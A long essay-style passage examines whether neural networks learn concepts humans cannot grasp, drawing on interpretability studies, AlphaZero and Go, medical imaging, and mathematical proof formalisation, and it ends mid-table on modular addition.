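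According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most of the trend then disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. So stronger networks increasingly agree that a robin's nearest neighbours are a sparrow and a wren, but not on how far apart the three are. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian view. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

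*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that bigger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and that two similar sets of numbers don't necessarily represent the same thing. It suggests looking at how networks use their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) took a similar approach with 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems, and reports that models with similar representations still disagreed in their reasoning. The results also didn't match the hypothesis's prediction that models should be most alike where they are right about the world.

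If the neighbours really do converge, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world leads different learners to the same concepts. But it would mainly be evidence that networks resemble other networks. Ilyas and colleagues noticed that an adversarial change made for one network often fools another trained separately, which they attribute to both having learned similar non-robust features. If so, networks can agree on patterns that people don't see, and their concepts can become more alike while also becoming stranger to us.

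To learn whether networks are converging on human concepts, researchers need to compare them with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out the argument that if stronger language models approach a shared picture of reality that brains also have, whatever makes the models converge should also make them more like brains. For vision, the results from Linsley and colleagues suggest that this relationship no longer holds in recent networks.

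Freiesleben and König point out that people have to communicate, which pushes them towards concepts that others also use, and that nothing in the training of an image classifier does the same. This seems right for classifiers, but a language model learns from billions of pages that people wrote to be understood, and it needs their concepts to predict what they will write next. This reasoning suggests that a network trained on proteins or on games against itself is more likely than a chatbot of similar strength to have concepts that people lack. Olah's curve doesn't account for what a network is trained on, because its horizontal axis shows only "strength".

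### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a language model has concepts that people lack, they might be in the part of its activity that researchers have not been able to describe. Researchers can measure that part with sparse autoencoders. They run the model up to a certain layer, replace the activity there with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and then run the remaining layers. If the reconstruction contains everything that matters for predicting text, the model will predict as well as before.

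The part of a network's activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the network's predictions. In 2024 Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced a single layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The same year, Wes Gurnee found that reconstruction errors in a much smaller model changed its predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size.

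Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the missing part and called it dark matter. A linear formula applied to the original activity could predict about half of this dark matter. Larger sparse autoencoders mostly failed on the same pieces of text as smaller ones, so adding features may not be enough. The half that the formula couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the other half, and the researchers suggested that the sparse autoencoder may create some of this error.

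The remainder could therefore contain at least three things: rare but familiar features, such as a particular street corner, that the dictionary had no room for; error that the tool introduced; and structure that the tool can't express. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree, but some features don't fit that description. In other work, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions breaks it into pieces, even though people can easily understand the circle once it is plotted.

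The remainder may still contain concepts humans cannot grasp, but its size is a poor estimate of how many there are. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists instability among the known failings of sparse autoencoders. Researchers who train two of them on the same model from different random starting points get different features. In one test from 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of the features matched. A feature that nobody can name may therefore be an artifact of one autoencoder's dictionary rather than part of the model.

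### Concepts that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its researchers looked for the parts of a model's activity that it could readily put into words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same or a later token, the lens uses the average effect of the first on the second over 1,000 prompts:

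$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the activity by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output layer gives a ranking of words. The top words are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say. While the model copied an unrelated sentence and, as instructed, worked out $3^2 - 2$ without writing it down, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

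The lens can read only a small part of the model's activity. In the middle layers, about 25 words are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in that activity. Most sparse autoencoder features lie outside the readable part, yet that part strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport it had chosen, into a readable part, which contained 6% to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. When they replaced the readable part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

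When the researchers suppressed the readable part throughout the middle layers, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy fell almost to zero on problems that required two steps of reasoning without writing them out. This is encouraging for people who hope to understand how models reason, because the model seems to do its flexible reasoning with the activity that is closest to words.

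One of the experiments shows that the other 90% or more need not consist of concepts with no words. The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. It broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Changing the numbers in the lens changed the answer to "65", but the same change in the first task had no effect on where the model broke the line. So the model was using an ordinary concept, the length of a line, in a form that the lens couldn't read. People similarly use a ball's speed to catch it without being able to state that speed.

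The researchers report that the features outside the readable part are mostly low-level and concern grammar and bookkeeping. They also report that at some points the lens produces words they can't make sense of. They don't know whether this is noise, a concept whose name is longer than one token, or something real that they fail to recognise. They also don't know how the readable part changes with model size, and testing Olah's curve would require knowing that.

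### What a name proves

A feature that researchers still can't name after a month of study may be an ordinary concept mixed with another one, half of a circular representation, or a phrase that their tool can only show word by word. Olah describes a small network his team studied that had memorised its training data. Its internal activity looked horribly messy, but it turned out that the network had given each training example its own feature and stored them all in superposition. Without this simple explanation, someone could easily have decided that the network was beyond understanding.

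After failing to name a feature, researchers would still have to rule out these possibilities, and then show that people can't learn the feature from well-chosen examples, before they could call it ungraspable. No published test has done this for any feature.

A name can also seem to fit part of a network and still be wrong. Olah points out that a neuron that responds to golden retrievers may actually detect floppy ears and respond to several other breeds. In the early days of Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking at them only on arithmetic, and he immediately found interesting patterns. When he went back to ordinary text, he found that the parts he thought he had identified were doing other things, and often mostly other things. If he had looked only at arithmetic, he would have given them the wrong names.

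Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Many concept names are based only on the first condition, which can be weak evidence. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically generated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. Some of the patterns that people find easy to name are evidently already present in the text and require no learned concept.

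There is also a selection effect, because researchers tend to publish the features they can explain and some tools can only return familiar answers. The Jacobian lens produces only words from the model's vocabulary, whatever the model is representing. The named concepts in Steerling-8B come from a list written before training. If a model did contain a concept that no human has, the lens would show the closest existing words, and a reader might mistake those for the concept itself.

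A fairer survey would pick features at random, give more weight to those with larger effects on the model's output, and report the failures along with the successes. It would matter which features people failed to name, because they could name 95% of them and still miss the ones that most affect the model's answers on problems where it beats every human expert.

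## Whether people can learn what stronger systems know

People may be able to learn a feature from examples even if nobody can name it. Researchers have tested this in chess, Go and medicine, where networks do some things that experts couldn't do before.

A chess player who repeats a program's move in a position she has memorised is imitating the program. If she also finds the right move in new positions of the same kind, she is using a concept. If she can tell a student what those positions have in common, she can explain the concept. Experts often use concepts they can't explain, as when a doctor recognises a rash but can't describe it. A person who can use a network's concept can predict some of the network's choices. If she can also explain the concept, she can teach it to others and argue about whether it is sound.

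### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found patterns in its internal activity that corresponded strongly to many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for ideas that human players lack (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). Their study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

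AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves and replies. The search ends with a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it has rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept lies behind the preference and that the network represents it as a single direction, $v$. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line, they solved

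$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The concept must be at least as strongly present all along the preferred line as along the rejected one. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed this inequality. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the vector simple.

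The researchers searched in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. Ideas that separate two such strong players probably emerged late in training. Even so, many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered the vectors twice.

As a first filter, the researchers tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept. They collected positions that exemplified the concept, then picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A control copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

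The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstructed it better than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

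Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues named them in the preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

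| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last row may contain a misprint. The journal version gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, and the preprint gives that player's final score as 44%. Both figures fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.

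The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-puzzle gains and losses in those proportions imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, which is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence of improvement.

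The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves and looked harder for them, but argue that top players are less prone to this because they routinely look for surprising ideas. They could have tested this by teaching some players with random AlphaZero positions, as they had done with the student program. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. The new puzzles may also have happened to be easier than the old ones, since there were only four of each per concept.

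One of the puzzles shows what a player would have to learn. A grandmaster put a bishop on the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's move weakens the black king, so the seemingly pointless detour helps White. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

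Any strong player can follow this explanation of one position. It is harder to say what the position shares with the concept's other positions. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept as using tactical threats to serve long-term aims, but they admit that the common element isn't obvious and that their method produces no written account. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, which suggests some ability to use the concept, but not to explain it. Neologism learning might supply a word for such a concept, but somebody would still have to work out what the word meant.

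The players may also have known some of these ideas already and undervalued them. In some cases in the preprint, a player mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant, for instance by giving less weight to the value of pieces. The novelty filter can't distinguish an idea that no human has from one that humans know but rarely use.

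These results support the view that some of AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar but learnable. They show little about how many are ungraspable, because the researchers chose concepts that another program could learn from a few examples, and looked only for those that the network represents as a single, sparse direction. The 97.6% of vectors that failed the first filter are not evidence of ungraspable concepts either, because many were familiar ideas or didn't generalise.

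### Where human concepts fade inside a chess network

A 2025 study of a different chess network seems to favour the pessimists. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested whether its activity distinguishes positions that illustrate a human concept, such as control of the centre, from positions that don't. Their best method was right about 80% to 85% of the time in early layers, but in most cases only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would be right about half the time.

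Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared the layers of one finished network, and a late layer is not a stronger player than an early one. The late layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used a concept such as control of the centre to compare moves, it may no longer need to represent it. We would expect human concepts to fade in the late layers whether the network used and then discarded them or replaced them with alien ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing a human concept in an early layer and seeing whether the move changes.

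The researchers also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Experts labelled 240 positions for six concepts. When the researchers applied detectors fitted on ordinary chess to Chess960, accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept. They take this to mean that the network has memorised patterns instead of learning general principles. But some of the drop may come from the detectors. The most flexible of the three methods, which uses the network's activity for the whole position, generally scored worst, as one would expect if there were too few labelled positions to fit it properly.

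### Go players after 2017

Go provides evidence from many more people. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by its 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo had estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move. Programs of similar strength became available to the public the next year, and professionals began to study with them.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They found that the moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a separate study by Choi and colleagues found that move quality had been fairly stable until 2017, then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by about two points within two years. Younger players improved much more than older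 ones.

Go also has something close to the control group that the chess study lacked, because South Korean players doing military service had no access to the new programs. They showed no significant improvement, while players with access got better. The programs therefore probably caused the improvement, although the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

It is harder to tell what the players learned. The programs that grade the moves are very similar to the ones players study, so a player who memorised the openings a program recommends would score well without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying and retaining its solutions.

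Shin and colleagues partly answer this. They also counted novel moves, meaning moves that departed from every earlier recorded game. After 2017 players made novel moves more often, and those moves were more strongly associated with good play than before. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues think the programs improve people's reasoning and encourage innovation, and don't just supply moves to copy. But a player who memorises a program's line and then plays it in a tournament also makes a novel move by this measure. A stronger test would give players positions they couldn't have prepared, as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

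The programs' ideas seem less alien in light of a longer history than they first did. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games, they found that players' choices had been getting closer to the program's long before it existed. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* adds that recent changes in Go openings also look less alien against this history. It also notes that games remain a rare example of people changing how they solve problems because of strategies a machine discovered.

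### A patient's sex in the retina

Neural networks have found information in medical images that experts had not noticed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors can't do this without special training. Given a photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time.

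That measure, called the AUC, is higher than the share of single photographs a network gets right. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 93%, but its network correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% of those from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 80% with a more varied group of patients. The networks clearly detect something real, but their performance depends a lot on the photographs.

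Researchers first looked for the signs with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Poplin's maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. Korot and colleagues' results pointed to the fovea, which provides sharp central vision. Heat maps don't show which features of a region matter, so a doctor who knew that the optic disc was important still wouldn't know whether men's discs were larger, darker or a different shape.

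In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a Japanese team instead measured features that eye doctors already had names for. Women's retinas were greener and bluer in the photographs, with a more oval optic disc and one artery closer to the fovea. A simple formula that combined these measurements to predict sex had an AUC of 77.9% among young adults. The best networks do considerably better, but Poplin's network learned from nearly 1.8 million images, so the gap doesn't show how much of the networks' advantage comes from signs nobody has named.

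In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to suggest signs and then tested them independently of it:

1. They trained a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied visualisations of how the network made its decisions and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female retinas.
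3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found significant differences in nine.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and confirmed five.

Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Testing on separate photographs matters because a researcher who checks many measurements on the same data will find some differences by chance. Delavari and colleagues make this criticism of the Japanese work, which tested about 40 measurements.

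They then taught the signs to 26 eye doctors in a brief session. Before it, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63, which means their average rose by roughly 2.63 times the spread between individual scores. If that spread were 5 percentage points, for instance, the average would have risen by about 13 points, from 50% to 63%. Even an effect this large therefore doesn't show that the doctors came close to the networks.

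These doctors could both use the signs on photographs and say what they were, which the grandmasters couldn't do with AlphaZero's concepts. They learned to do part of the task, but they may not have learned to use the same features as the network. Delavari and colleagues treated the visualisations as inspiration, not as an accurate account of the network's method. They confirmed that the five differences exist in human eyes, but this doesn't show that changing them would change the network's answer. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind networks' predictions as elusive.

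### Recorded race in X-rays

Researchers have had less success with a similar puzzle in X-rays. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict a patient's recorded race from medical images, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. Radiologists know of no sign that would let them do this. The researchers worried that a diagnostic system could treat groups of patients differently without anyone noticing.

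The researchers looked for the cue but could not identify it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 55%, and patients' diseases gave 61%, so neither could explain the result. The networks still did well on parts of the image, and even on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

In 2024 William Lotter found that how hospitals take and process X-rays partly explains how networks predict race from them. Varying settings such as contrast and how closely the image was cropped changed how likely networks were to predict each race. Some of these differences reflected biases in the data sets, where hospitals had imaged different groups of patients somewhat differently. This is easy to understand once somebody has found it, and adjusting for it also reduced a known bias in diagnosis. But Lotter didn't claim to have found the whole cue, and nobody seems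 to have given a complete account since.

The missing part could be an unfamiliar concept or a large number of tiny differences that the network adds together. If the cue consists of 10,000 slight differences in brightness, a researcher could understand every one and still lack the patience and eyesight to use them. Race is also a social category that hospitals record in different ways, so there may be no single physical sign to find.

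The X-ray case shows how long the search for a cue can take. Hospitals want to know now whether a diagnostic system uses race, and discovering the cue after twenty years of work wouldn't help them much. They can still test whether the system makes more mistakes for one group than for another without knowing what the cue is.

### Findings read from biological models

Networks trained on proteins or DNA are a promising place to look for new knowledge, because their training data contain little human opinion about what matters. In a 2025 study, Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. At most 46 individual neurons per layer matched such concepts.

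One feature was active on the Nudix box, a pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose entry in a major database didn't list that pattern. Simon and Zou found the pattern listed for that protein in another database, which confirmed that it was missing from the first. This is a modest discovery, because biologists already had the concept and needed only to apply it to one more protein.

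In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that Prima Mente had trained on fragments of DNA from blood, and that could help detect Alzheimer's disease. The researchers examined how the model made its predictions and concluded that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they say nobody had previously proposed as a sign of the disease. They then built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

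The result needs independent confirmation, especially since Goodfire's business is interpretability and the way a laboratory handles blood can change the lengths of DNA fragments. But people can state the finding in one sentence and test it without the model. Biologists already had the concept of fragment length, as they did the Nudix box, so they could get a new claim from the model without having to learn a new concept.

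## What mathematics shows about knowledge that is hard to understand

Mathematics is a better test of whether people can absorb difficult knowledge than the Alzheimer's finding, which takes one sentence to state. Students usually need several years of university courses before they can work with a scheme, one of the basic objects of modern geometry. Yet every proof divides, at least in principle, into steps so small that a patient person could check each one without knowing what the whole proof is about. People can therefore be sure that a mathematical result is true long before they understand it, and we can look at what happens next.

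### Checking a proof and understanding it

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and treated proving theorems as only part of the answer. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he often insisted that mathematics consists of ways of seeing and thinking rather than definitions, theorems and proofs.

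One of his examples was the derivative. People can think of it as the slope of a curve, as speed at an instant, as the best straight-line approximation, or as a set of rules for manipulating symbols. A student who knows only the rules can confirm that the derivative of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, but may not know why setting a derivative to zero helps to find the highest point of a curve.

People can also believe they understand a proof before anyone has checked it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* discusses Thurston's remark that experts quickly believed the proof because of its high-level ideas. The experts were right about the approach, but a referee then found a serious gap that Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

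Thurston had a personal stake in this argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering an article by Jaffe and Quinn that had used his own work, not fully published, as an example of speculative mathematics. In reply, they stressed reliable proofs in the written record. The distinction between checking and understanding doesn't depend on who was right.

### Proofs too long for one reader

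A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. Each belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof that this fairly short list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

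Mathematicians announced the proof in 1983, but it had a gap, which two of them closed in 2004 with another 1,221 pages (Huxiu, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). For two decades, anyone who used the classification was relying on an incomplete proof. Only a few specialists understood the proof well, and as they grew older some of them began to write a shorter, better organised version, partly so that the knowledge wouldn't be lost when they died.

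In October 2026 the company Axiom reported that its AI agents had translated the whole classification into Lean, a programming language for proofs. The agents took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with the result, and that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

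At least one error needed more than a small correction. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important intermediate result, which they reached by a different route. Huxiu reports that the original papers contained 34 major logical problems and that Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, helped to repair this one. The classification theorem was still correct, although no single specialist had checked the whole proof. This gives some hope that a large team could understand a large neural network piece by piece.

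The four-colour theorem raised a different worry. According to the theorem, any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by contradiction. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered such a map with as few countries as possible. They showed that it must contain at least one fragment from a list of well over a thousand. They then showed that, for every fragment on the list, a four-colouring of a smaller map would give a four-colouring of the whole map. Since all smaller maps need only four colours, the counterexample can't exist.

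The simplest fragment is a country with three neighbours. Once the rest of the map has been coloured with four colours, the country's neighbours use at most three of them, so one is left for the country. Most fragments on the list involve far more possible colourings, and a computer spent over 1,000 hours on them. Mathematicians could follow the strategy but not all of the cases.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it from beginning to end, but nobody could do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He thought belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, like belief in the reading of an instrument. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept new results that a genius called Simon justifies only with the words "Simon says", because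 Simon has always been right. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although we have better evidence for trusting the computer.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer merely extends their ability to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that any long calculation on paper also requires trust, such as in one's memory or a colleague's arithmetic. These are good replies to the question of whether we know the theorem is true, and later work strengthened them. Other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 fragments in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal check of the whole proof in 2005.

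The replies don't help much with understanding. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to know why the theorem was true, not just that it was. An AI system that announces correct results without reasons is in Simon's position. If it supplies a formal proof, nobody has to trust it, but people may understand no more than the Martians did.

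The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is even harder to understand, because it has no strategy that explains the answer. It concerns whether the whole numbers from 1 to $N$ can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and then 12 and 13 can't both be blue, because $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that such a colouring is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825.

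There are $2^{7825}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours, far too many to try. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors worked through in about two days. The full proof was 200 terabytes long. Reading it at one character per second would take over six million years.

Every step of the proof is as easy as the one about 3, 4 and 5. But nobody can say why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no reason beyond the million cases. Heule and Kullmann later used the word "alien" for true statements that have only very long proofs. This is another sense of the word, and it doesn't imply a concept humans cannot grasp, since a child could learn every concept in this proof. Nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible.

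### What Scholze learned from a formal check

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. The theorem was the foundation of their attempt to bring the real numbers into a new framework for geometry. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, suspected that nobody else had gone through the details, and still had some doubts. A group of volunteers led by Johan Commelin took on the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They verified the hardest part in the proof assistant Lean within about six months and finished the rest in July 2022.

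The proof was correct, and checking it also taught Scholze why it worked. He had struggled to keep all its parts in mind at once, but Lean always showed exactly what remained to be proved. To formalise one step, the volunteers had to work through some geometry of convex shapes, which are shapes without dents. This made Scholze realise that the main idea of his proof, which he had not seen when he wrote it, was to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

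So even the author of a proof may understand it only partly, and going through it in tiny steps can help. But the people who gained this understanding were doing the work themselves, and had to choose definitions, ask Scholze questions and look for simpler arguments. AI agents now do much of this work. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Checking is now much faster, but people may learn nothing from a check they take no part in.

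### Short truths with enormous proofs

Logicians have proved that in any formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, some short true statements have only enormously long proofs. The theorems above may have short proofs that nobody has found, but not every theorem with a long proof has a short one.

Every provable statement has a shortest proof. Let $L(n)$ be the length of the longest of these shortest proofs among statements of $n$ symbols. If a computer could calculate an upper limit for $L(n)$, it could determine whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a computer can't do this for every statement. So it can't calculate such a limit, and $L(n)$ eventually outgrows $2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and every other function that a computer can calculate.

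Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, says that a stronger system can shorten some of these proofs by as much as you like. Let $L_S(\varphi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of a statement $\varphi$ in a system $S$, and $L_T(\varphi)$ the same for a suitable stronger system $T$. For every computable function $f$, there are infinitely many statements provable in both systems with

$$L_S(\varphi) > f\big(L_T(\varphi)\big)$$

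A similar example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in $S$ with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and $S$ could prove that by checking the proof, so $S$ would contradict itself. The sentence is therefore true if $S$ is consistent. $S$ can also prove the sentence by ruling out every string with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols, but that proof has at least $10^{100}$ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system that can assume $S$ is consistent can use the short argument instead.

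New concepts can also make proofs much shorter. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos described an inference whose proof would need more symbols than the universe has room for if the logic allows statements only about individual objects. If it also allows statements about properties of objects, the proof fits on about a page.

Pessimists are right that some truths have no short account in a given vocabulary. Moving to a stronger system doesn't remove the problem, because each system has its own short truths with enormous proofs. But people can change the vocabulary, and the new account may be easy to follow. The theorem also doesn't show that any useful truth about the world, or about a particular network, has this property, and logicians constructed many of the known examples to have it.

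### How a small network adds

A network can also learn mathematics that nobody programmed into it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, $50 + 80 = 130$, which leaves a remainder of 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. It learned to add pairs it had never seen only after much more training.

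When the researchers examined the trained weights, they found that the network added with sines and cosines. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the angles with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The network used several circles at once. On one of them, each step from a number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. After removing whole turns, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The cosine of their sum is then

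$$(0.341 \times 0.849) - (0.940 \times -0.528) = 0.786$$

The sine, calculated in the same way, is 0.619. Together, these two values determine the angle as 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on this circle.

The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score equal to the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum. The right answer, here 17, always gets 1. But on this circle 25 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost a whole turn and bring 25 very close to 17. To separate such close answers, the network adds up the scores from five circles with different step sizes.

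| Size of step, in 113ths of a turn | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 25 |
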